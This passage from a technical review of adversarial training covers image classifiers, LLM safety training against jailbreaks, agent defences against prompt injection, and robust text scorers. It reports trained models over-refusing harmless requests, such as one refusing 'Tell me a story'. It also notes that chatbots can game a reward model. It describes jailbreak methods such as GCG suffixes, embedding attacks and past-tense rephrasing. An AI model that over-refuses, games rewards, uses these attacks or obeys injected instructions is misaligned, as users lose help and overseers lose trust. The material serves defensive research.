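| Warping | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| Union of the four attacks | 1.24% | 31.27% |

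Union accuracy rose by 30 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.74, so the penalty is worthwhile if attackers alter more than about 5% of inputs. The penalty had almost no effect on accuracy against the seen attack. Training time rose from about 8.5 hours to between 11 and 17.

The gain shrinks as the list of attacks grows. In a second experiment, the researchers used a weight of 0.5 and twelve attacks, including simulated snow, JPEG compression artefacts and a kaleidoscope pattern. Union accuracy rose from 0.10% to 5.94%, and average accuracy from 44.25% to 48.92%. Accuracy fell slightly against three of the twelve attacks. After training on ℓ∞ attacks, union accuracy rose from 1.31% to 5.52%.

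Most of the first gain comes from warping, where the evidence is weaker. The researchers tested ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness with AutoAttack, but used only a 20-step gradient attack for warping and colour shifts. Short attacks of this type can overstate robustness. In the 2022 experiments, a network trained on ten-step colour attacks had 86.62% accuracy under ten steps but 39.11% under 100. The 48.23% accuracy against warping, and therefore the union figure, could be too high.

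Replacing the attack in the penalty with random noise gave about the same union accuracy over the twelve attacks. Penalizing the distance between the logits for the clean image and a copy with uniform noise gave 6.23%. However, accuracy was lower than with the adversarial penalty, both on clean images (88.34% compared with 89.57%) and against the seen attack (66.66% compared with 70.29%). Using an attack in the penalty seems to matter more for keeping robustness to the seen attack than for extending it to others.

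The 2025 study mainly concerns developers who update a network as they learn of new attacks. Starting from the ℓ2-trained networks, the researchers added warping, ℓ∞ attacks and colour shifts one at a time, training for ten more epochs after each addition. For each batch, they picked one known attack, favouring those with the highest recent loss. At the end, the network trained with the penalty had higher clean accuracy than the one trained without it (87.62% against 86.64%) and higher union accuracy (34.92% against 29.44%).

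However, adding the warping attack to the penalised network's training cut its union accuracy over all four attacks from 31.27% to 15.29%, because it lost protection against the ℓ∞ attack, which it had not yet trained on. The final network's union accuracy was less than four points higher than that of the first, which had trained on one attack. The penalty generally gave smaller gains on Imagenette and no improvement on CIFAR-100.

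### Making clean and attacked features indistinguishable

Several methods that keep the clean loss were designed with unseen attacks in mind. They should do badly against those attacks if resisting them requires replacing the clean loss with an adversarial one.

Pouya Bashivan and colleagues proposed adversarial feature desensitisation in 2021. The method borrows from domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model from one kind of data to another. Training lowers both the clean error and a divergence, which measures how much the features of clean and attacked images differ. Their sum is an upper bound on the error on attacked images.

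The domain-invariant method of Levi and colleagues has a similar basis. They bound the loss on attacked images by four terms, two of which do not depend on the trained network. The other two are the network's loss on clean images, measured against the best clean model, and the discrepancy between the clean and attacked distributions. To reduce the discrepancy, they add a second classifier that predicts from the network's features whether an image has been attacked. This classifier learns to reduce its error, while the feature layers receive its gradient with the sign reversed and learn to increase that error. If the features retain no information about the attack, the classifier can do no better than chance, and its cross-entropy is 0.69.

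The full objective is

clean loss + λ × robustness term − r × loss of the second classifier

The robustness term is either the adversarial loss or the KL penalty from TRADES. On CIFAR-10, a wide 34-layer network had 89.59% clean accuracy and 49.85% AutoAttack accuracy with the adversarial loss, compared with 85.25% and 53.75% with the KL penalty. Removing the second classifier from the adversarial-loss version lowered clean accuracy by 1.82 points and accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.5 points. That ablation keeps the clean loss, so it does not show what the clean loss contributes.

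### Risk extrapolation

Ibrahim and colleagues treat each attack as a separate domain and unaltered images as one more. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained on four domains: clean images, ℓ∞ PGD, the CW attack, and DeepFool, which looks for a nearby decision boundary. Risk extrapolation minimises

average loss over the domains + β × variance of the losses across the domains

The variance penalty pushes the network to do equally well on every domain, in the hope that it will cope with more extreme ones.

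The clean images have a smaller role than this formula suggests. Differentiating it shows that the effective weight on domain i is

(1 + 2β × (Lᵢ − average loss)) / number of domains

The researchers set β to 10 in most experiments. Suppose the clean loss is 0.6 and the three attack losses are 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6, so the average of all four is 1.1. The effective weights, in that order, are −2.25, −0.75, 1.25 and 2.75. They still sum to 1, but the clean loss has a negative weight, so lowering it would make the objective worse. With β at 10, the clean weight turns negative once the clean loss is more than 0.05 below the average. The method can therefore end up working against clean accuracy, as Chandna's penalty does by design, even though the training set includes clean images.

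The table below gives the CIFAR-10 results. "MSD" trains without clean images, on a single attack that takes the most damaging of an ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 step at each iteration. The version with risk extrapolation instead trains on clean images and three separate PGD attacks.

| Training | Clean | All ℓp attacks tested | ℓp attacks no model trained on | Warping | Colour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
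| ℓ∞ PGD only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 28.9% | 12.1% | 50.5% |
| Average over four domains | 80.0% | 14.2% | 16.9% | 4.0% | 24.5% |
| The same with risk extrapolation | 76.8% | 23.5% | 27.9% | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| MSD | 78.6% | 16.5% | 27.4% | 17.6% | 56.0% |
| MSD with risk extrapolation | 77.4% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 22.7% | 58.2% |

Risk extrapolation raises the headline result to 23.5%, from 16.9% for the network trained on ℓ∞ PGD alone. Much of this lead comes from the CW attack, which causes most of the ℓ∞ network's errors and which risk extrapolation used in training. The CW attack also had no limit on the size of its changes, so it is hard to compare with the others. On the ℓp attacks that no model trained on, ℓ∞ training was one percentage point better than risk extrapolation.

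Results on warping and colour shifts are stronger evidence, since no model trained on either. Compared with ℓ∞ training, risk extrapolation raised accuracy against warping from 12.1% to 31.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, for a break-even share of 17%. Averaging over the same domains without the variance penalty did worse than ℓ∞ training on both, so the benefit came from the penalty and not just from mixing clean images with several attacks.

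On MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy over the full set of attacks from 3.4% to 25.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 90.0%. It was less useful against natural corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and noise, where average accuracy was 48.2% with risk extrapolation and 52.3% with ℓ∞ training.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated training, which rejects low-confidence inputs, also keeps a clean loss. The larger the change to an image, the closer its training target is to equal probabilities for all classes, so the network should be unsure about changes larger than the training limit. Dai and colleagues describe the aim as generalising from ℓ∞ training to stronger attacks.

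The objective does not control the network's confidence outside the permitted set, so this protection also depends on the network's behaviour carrying over to new attacks. Its success rates are not comparable with union accuracy, because a rejected image counts as a defence even though the network has not classified it. Rejecting images suits an upload filter backed by human reviewers better than a car that has to respond to a sign at once.

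Enyi Jiang and Gagandeep Singh designed RAMP for robustness to several ℓp attacks at once. It compares the parameter updates from ordinary training on clean images with those from adversarial training, and keeps the parts of the ordinary updates that agree with the adversarial ones. This lets clean images contribute without a fixed weight on a clean loss.

### Comparing the three settings on unseen attacks

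An ideal experiment would keep the robustness term fixed and change only the natural-data term. Of the robustness terms described in the first section, only the loss under a second attack makes all three settings both useful and distinct. None of the experiments above has that design, so the available comparisons are indirect.

Levi and colleagues trained wide 34-layer networks on ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 0.031, then tested them on CIFAR-10 with other kinds of attacks.

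| Method | Label loss | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ1 attack, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only | Adversarial | 85.10% | 76.82% | 76.17% |
| TRADES | Clean | 84.92% | 76.57% | 75.52% |
| MART | Adversarial | 83.62% | 75.07% | 75.95% |
| Domain-invariant, KL penalty | Clean | 85.25% | 76.05% | 74.84% |
| Domain-invariant, adversarial loss | Clean and adversarial | 89.59% | 80.51% | 80.00% |

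The method with both label losses did best, and MART came last against the ℓ2 attack. But the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, since the ℓ2 attack lowered accuracy by 8.3 to 9.2 points for all five methods. Every network was also far more accurate under these attacks than under the one it had trained on, where accuracy against 20-step PGD was at most 58.43%. The test therefore provides little evidence about unseen attacks that are hard to resist.

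Variation regularisation is a harder test, because Dai and colleagues also combined it with TRADES. The combination uses the clean loss as the natural-data term and keeps the variation penalty. They used the same 18-layer network and the same unseen attacks as before, with a TRADES weight of 6. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then union accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

| Label loss | Penalty | Trained on ℓ2 attacks | Trained on ℓ∞ attacks |
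|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | None | 88.49% / 0.33% | 82.83% / 2.48% |
| Clean | KL | 86.79% / 1.00% | 82.67% / 3.64% |
| Adversarial | Variation | 85.21% / 11.77% | 72.91% / 12.59% |
| Clean | KL and variation | 79.81% / 14.67% | 79.11% / 11.78% |

Adding the variation penalty raised union accuracy by 8 to 14 points with either label loss. Changing the label loss had a smaller and less consistent effect. After ℓ2 training, the adversarial loss with variation is more accurate overall than the clean-loss version unless attackers alter more than 65% of inputs. After ℓ∞ training, the clean-loss version is more accurate unless they alter more than 88%. Weakening the variation penalty does not make the adversarial loss a better choice after ℓ∞ training. At a weight of 0.3, it gave 79.36% clean accuracy, about the same as the clean-loss version, but only 8.28% union accuracy.

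In a wide 28-layer network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, the clean-loss version had higher clean accuracy (75.99% vs. 72.73%) and union accuracy (15.08% vs. 14.72%) than the adversarial-loss version. Some of that lead may come from the KL penalty that accompanied the clean loss, or from the different variation weights. Even so, the results suggest that resisting unseen attacks does not require an adversarial loss in the natural-data term.

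## The benign-data term in language model training

In image training, both loss terms use the same images, clean in one and altered in the other. Safety training for chatbots uses different inputs for each term. The adversarial loss covers harmful requests, which the model should refuse however an attacker disguises them. The benign-data term, which researchers call a utility loss or a retain loss, covers ordinary requests, which the model should answer. Without this term, a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything, so leaving it out can do far more damage than leaving out the clean loss in image training.

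### Two terms on different prompts

A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that product. Cross-entropy therefore works much as it does for a classifier, with the desired reply in place of the correct label.

The inequality between clean and adversarial loss holds for images because S(x), the set of permitted versions of an image x, includes x itself. In language model training, if x is a harmful request, S(x) contains that request and its disguised versions, but not benign requests such as one for a soup recipe. The inequality therefore does not cover benign requests, and a low adversarial loss puts no limit on the loss for them.

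Suppose a model gives the same refusal a probability of 0.99 for every prompt. Its loss on an attacked harmful request is 0.01. When an ordinary request asks for a recipe, the recipe can have a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss on that request is at least 4.6.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, proposed a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each adversarial example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply that the attacker wants, and a safe reply, which is always a one-line refusal. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

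- toward loss: −log p(safe reply | x + δ)
- away loss: log p(harmful reply | x + δ)
- utility loss: −log p(good reply | ordinary request)

Here δ is the attack. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the attack shifts these numbers in ten steps that make the harmful reply more likely. Each shift is limited to 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The shifted embeddings generally match no real words, so nobody could type this attack into a chatbot, but it takes little computation. An earlier method, R2D2, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, searched for actual text instead. It needed 2,570 passes through the model for each example, compared with 20 for CAT, and its full training took at least 299 times as much computation.

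The toward loss raises the probability of a refusal under attack. The attack optimizes embeddings to make the harmful reply as likely as possible, but other embeddings might make the refusal less likely, so the loss is not a true worst case. Xhonneux and colleagues suggested a second attack aimed at the refusal but left it for future work because of the extra computation.

The attack does search for the worst case of the away loss. If it finds the true maximum, the harmful reply is no more likely on the unaltered request than under attack. But this loss has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful reply's probability from e⁻¹⁰ to e⁻²⁰ improves the objective by 10, although the model would almost never write that reply in either case. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set thresholds for the toward and away losses. Once a loss passes its threshold, further improvement counts for a thousandth of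 its normal value.

The utility loss is ordinary cross-entropy on UltraChat200k, a collection of everyday conversations. Mazeika's team had added such a term to R2D2 because they found that models trained without it learned to refuse all prompts.

Xhonneux and colleagues also propose CAPO, which has no utility loss term. It compares the trained model's odds of giving the safe reply over the harmful one under attack with the original model's odds without an attack. The loss is lowest when the log of the ratio of these odds is 1/(2β). With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the odds under attack should be about 7.4 times the original model's odds. Because the target is finite, the loss doesn't keep pushing the model away from its starting point, as an away loss without a threshold would.

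To measure over-refusal, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful training data. For each model, the table shows the share of these requests it answered, followed by the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to a harmful request.

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2 billion parameters) | 100% / 70% | 100% / 5% | 100% / 17.5% |
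| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 97.5% / 25% | 65% / 5% | 90% / 0% |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 100% / 75% | 97.5% / 0% | 72.5% / 0% |

Models can avoid total refusal without a separate utility loss, and adding one does not reliably prevent partial refusal. Phi-3-mini, trained with the loss, still refused about a third of the harmless requests, and Zephyr, trained without it, refused more than a quarter. Each request changes a score by 2.5 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

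Standard ability tests can miss over-refusal. A Zephyr model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, yet it scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary Zephyr model. Safety tests usually wrap each message in a chat template, as in normal use, with markers that show who is speaking. MMLU usually omits these markers, so the model can behave differently on the two tests.

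The R2D2 model had also learned to associate commands with harm, since most harmful requests in its training data were commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the same request began with "Could you please". It also complied with harmful requests when they were worded politely. The utility data had kept the model helpful in general conversation but had not taught it to distinguish harmful content from imperative phrasing.

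### Rephrased requests in MixAT

CAT protects less well against attacks that rewrite the whole request. *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three terms in its objective, but starts half of the embedding attacks from a persuasive rephrasing of the harmful request instead of its original wording. A variant also trains on GCG attacks.

The next table shows the share of 40 harmful behaviours for which at least one of seven test methods succeeded, which corresponds to one minus union accuracy. XSTest measures how often a model complies with safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

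| Model | Training | At least one attack succeeds | Simple harmless requests answered | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 70% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | 92.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 92.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
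| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 15% | 90% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 87.5% | 46.8% |

On Zephyr, MixAT is at least as good as CAT on every measure here. On Qwen, it is somewhat less helpful but much more robust. The earlier break-even formula can compare the two if q is the share of requests that are attacked and harmful. MixAT is then better when q exceeds 13% if all other requests are as tricky as those in XSTest, or 3% if they are as easy as the 40 simple ones. Ordinary users mostly send easy requests, so 3% is probably closer to the truth.

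### A KL retain loss and a wider range of prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that these methods search too narrowly. An embedding attack searches close to each training request, but the training requests cover few of the ways to ask for something harmful. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to make the trained model comply.

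Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given a harmful reply, the model generates prompts that could plausibly have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective for each, and applied CAT's embedding attack to those prompts.

They also changed the objective. Their retain loss is the average over ordinary prompts of

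KL(original model's output, trained model's output)

Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the conversation in the dataset continues with the first. At the start of training, the cross-entropy loss is 0.51, and minimising it pushes the first probability towards 1. The KL loss is zero, so it doesn't change either probability. Cross-entropy can therefore change how a model writes even when its replies were already good, while the KL loss penalises any change from the original model's probabilities. Unlike the KL penalty in TRADES, this KL loss involves no attack, since both models see the same unaltered prompt.

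A comparison by Dékány and colleagues suggests that this choice affects both capability and robustness. They retrained Zephyr with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal signals. One version was named for a KL loss and the other for supervised fine-tuning. The KL version scored 55.4% on MMLU, close to the original 56.2%, while the supervised version fell to 22.9%, no better than guessing. But the KL version was more vulnerable, with at least one attack succeeding on 97.5% of behaviours, compared with 52.5% for the supervised version. Keeping a model close to its original behaviour can also preserve its weaknesses, though other differences between the two runs may have contributed to these results.

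Second, Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds on the toward and away losses and found that this improved robustness. They made both changes to their CAT baseline too, so comparing it with DAT mainly tests the new prompts. The table covers 100 harmful behaviours, and MixAT refers to the variant with GCG.

| Model | Training | Any attack succeeds | Diffusion attack succeeds | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
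|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100% | 98% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 36% | 32% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 99% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 93% | 92% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 18% | 14% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

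MixAT's failure rate on Qwen was 5% in its own tests and 75% here, mostly because of the diffusion attack, which it had not trained on. That attack was not really new to DAT, whose training prompts came from the same kind of generator. On Llama, the success rates of the other four attacks add up to 17% for CAT and 18% for DAT, so DAT's advantage there comes entirely from the diffusion attack. On Qwen, DAT also did better against three of the other four.

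The retain weight works like the loss weights in image training. When Hu and colleagues varied it and the number of attack steps on Llama, higher compliance on XSTest generally came with less robustness to the diffusion attack. DAT had the better trade-off throughout. Increasing the number of harmful training prompts for each behaviour from one to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed near 40%.

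### Training without the benign term

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) provides the clearest test of the benign term. Its method trains a model under attack to match a frozen copy of itself, which sees the original harmful request and refuses it. The training replies come from the attacked model, so it also learns to switch to refusing after it has begun to comply. A benign term, called an anchor, applies the same kind of matching to ordinary prompts.

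After one round of training, Llama-3-8B's XSTest compliance was 75.6% with the anchor and 0% without it, compared with 80% for the original model. Supervised training on fixed refusals gave 40.4% with an anchor and 1.2% without. Removing the anchor led to almost total refusal in both cases, but the two anchors differ in form, so these figures do not show which main objective is better.

More rounds of training brought over-refusal back even with the anchor. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 31.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, down from 84.0%, though its MMLU score fell by less than a point. At least one attack succeeded on 14% of harmful behaviours, compared with 44% for DAT in the same tests, but DAT complied with 50.0% of the safe XSTest prompts. By the break-even formula, self-distillation is better only if attacked requests exceed 39% of the total, again assuming that all other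 requests resemble those in XSTest.

Many of the mistakes seem to come from single words. The Qwen model refused 68% of safe prompts that used a word with a second, harmful meaning and 64% of safe prompts that used violent figures of speech, compared with 8% and 4% for the original model. Some replies called a request inappropriate and then answered it.

For Llama, Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced half of the anchor's everyday prompts with safe ones that resemble harmful requests. After seven rounds, Llama's XSTest compliance was 44.0%, or 55% of its original rate, while Qwen had kept 37% of its own. The new prompts may have helped, but the models also differed in learning rate and in the instructions given to the frozen copy.

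XSTest scores are comparable only within a single paper. For the undefended Llama-3-8B, Dékány and colleagues report 98.0% compliance, Akhondzadeh and colleagues 80.0%, and Hu and colleagues 66.0%. Attack results also vary between papers. DAT's overall failure rate on Qwen was 18% in its own paper and 44% in the later tests, where an attack that rewrites requests with a second language model succeeded much more often.

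### Why worst-case weighting leaves out the utility loss

All of these methods average the adversarial loss over the training examples, so a few requests that still get through have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead give each adversarial example a weight proportional to

exp(loss / T)

where a smaller T puts more emphasis on the worst cases. With T = 1, three examples with losses of 0.5, 1 and 3 get 7%, 11% and 82% of the weight. With T = 10, they get 30%, 32% and 38%. The method, WARDEN, adjusts T during training and can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT.

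When the objective has a utility loss, WARDEN adds it separately as a plain average, to preserve ordinary abilities and prevent excessive refusal. The form of the losses suggests why weighting them together would cause trouble. The adversarial loss is the log probability of the harmful reply minus that of the safe reply, so it can fall far below zero as training succeeds, while cross-entropy on ordinary replies can't. Under one shared weighting with T = 1, an ordinary conversation with a loss of 1 would get about 36 million times the weight of a harmful request with a loss of −16.4. Early in training, a few successful attacks could instead take almost all the weight from ordinary conversations. The weighting would also favour the ordinary replies that are hardest to predict, which may just be unusual text.

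Keeping the utility loss outside the weighted sum of adversarial losses preserves the weight on ordinary conversations. The weights on the adversarial examples always sum to 1, so emphasising the hardest ones takes weight only from the other adversarial examples.

A model trained with a benign-data term can still over-refuse. On Zephyr, one version of WARDEN lowered average attack success over four attacks from CAT's 7.5% to 3.88%, and raised the share of harmless requests answered from 90% to 100%. On Llama-3-8B, the same version lowered attack success to 0% but answered only 65% of harmless requests. Another version kept Llama's utility close to CAT's and lowered attack success from 6.25% to 4.50%.

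### Adversarial training on harmless tasks

The third setting for images puts an adversarial loss in the natural-data term. The chatbot counterpart would be to search for changes to a harmless request that make the model refuse it, then train the model to answer anyway. None of the objectives described so far does this, because they leave their utility prompts unaltered. The anchor prompts that resemble harmful requests come close, but nobody optimised them against the model during training.

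Defences against prompt injection are closer still. An agent that reads emails or web pages for a user may find instructions that an attacker has hidden there. The user's task is harmless, so the agent should ignore the hidden instructions and finish the task rather than refuse, which would stop the attack but leave the task undone.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compares two ways of training agents to resist injected instructions. In supervised training, the agent learns to take the same actions with injected text present as it took without it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the user's task and gets a reward of 1 if it completes it without carrying out the injected task, and 0 otherwise. Both methods also train on clean tasks. The supervised objective is therefore a clean loss plus an adversarial loss on harmless tasks, much like half-and-half training for images.

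The training uses a fixed collection of successful attacks, so its adversarial loss is not guaranteed to bound the loss on clean tasks. The highest loss over all permitted injections, including no injection, would be an upper bound on it.

He and colleagues trained on one set of simulated tasks and tested on another. Each cell gives the share of 97 clean tasks completed, then the highest success rate of three unseen attacks on 40 tasks. Two automated attack generators, RL-Hammer and PIPETTE-Red, supplied the training injections.

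| Training injections | Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 61.86% / – | 40.21% / – |
| RL-Hammer | Supervised | 49.48% / 15.0% | 15.46% / 15.0% |
| RL-Hammer | Reinforcement | 54.64% / 27.5% | 29.90% / 25.0% |
| PIPETTE-Red | Supervised | 58.76% / 2.5% | 29.90% / 5.0% |
| PIPETTE-Red | Reinforcement | 59.79% / 20.0% | 35.05% / 10.0% |

With the RL-Hammer data, Qwen completed 12 fewer clean tasks after supervised training and 7 fewer after reinforcement learning. Llama lost more than half of its successes under supervised training. Including clean tasks in the training mix was therefore not enough to preserve ability. He et al. suggest that supervised training gives an agent no guidance once it departs from the recorded actions, so it may abandon tasks whenever a document contains something that looks like a command. Reinforcement learning has a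 different weakness, because its single reward gives 0 both to an agent that stops too early and to one that obeys the attacker, although the two mistakes need opposite corrections.

PIPETTE-Red rewards attacks that use new strategies, and training on its data improved both measures in every comparison with RL-Hammer. It also produced more attacks, so variety may not be the only reason for the improvement. More varied attacks could improve clean performance if they make the agent less likely to treat one kind of wording as a sign of danger.

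The full PIPETTE method also gives feedback on each token. The developer knows which text is the injection during training, so the method can compare how likely the agent's words would be if it had been told to ignore that text with how likely they would be if it had been told to obey it. Words that fit the first instruction better get a higher reward. Together with training to reason about suspicious text, this brought clean-task success to 64.95% on Qwen and 41.24% on Llama. These are gains of only three tasks and one task over the original models, so they are better evidence that ability was preserved than that it improved. The more effective of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 2.5% of tasks with the hardened Llama model, compared with 17.5% for the original.

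### Text-scoring models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that robustness came with little or no loss of performance on clean data. The paper studies models that score texts instead of writing replies. Retrievers find relevant passages in a large collection, rerankers put them in order, and reward models rate chatbot replies. An attack succeeds if it wrongly raises a text's score, for example by moving an irrelevant passage to the top.

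Here both terms use the same examples. The PGD version minimises the clean loss plus the loss after a one-step attack on their embeddings. A combined version also penalises score increases after spelling changes, token swaps or inserted text. The table gives average performance on ordinary tasks, then the success rate of attacks that insert an unrelated sentence.

| Model | Ordinary training | PGD | Combined |
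|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 57.0 / 31.2% | 58.1 / 28.2% | 57.7 / 10.4% |
| Reranker | 61.5 / 21.1% | 62.2 / 20.1% | 62.4 / 0.32% |
| Reward model | 63.3 / 2.33% | 63.3 / 1.99% | 62.9 / 0.03% |

The clean and adversarial losses conflict less in this setting because both train the model to rank good texts above bad ones. The model also has no equivalent of refusing every request, which would lower one loss but sharply raise the other.

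The way Tamber and colleagues chose the training strength also made this result more likely. They picked the medium strength, used in the table, for its low loss on held-out data, so they would have rejected a setting that seriously harmed clean performance. The protection was also limited. Combined training raised the average number of simple edits needed to fool the reranker from 122 to 273, but the attack still succeeded 80.8% of the time. Token-swapping searches fooled every retriever in every test.

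A stronger version of combined training raised a reward model's clean loss above that of ordinary training. But a chatbot trained with that reward model won 46.5% of comparisons against one trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 42.5%, as judged by another language model. Training a chatbot this way in effect attacks the reward model, because it can reinforce replies that score well without being good. Robustness can therefore improve the chatbot even when the reward model's clean accuracy falls slightly.
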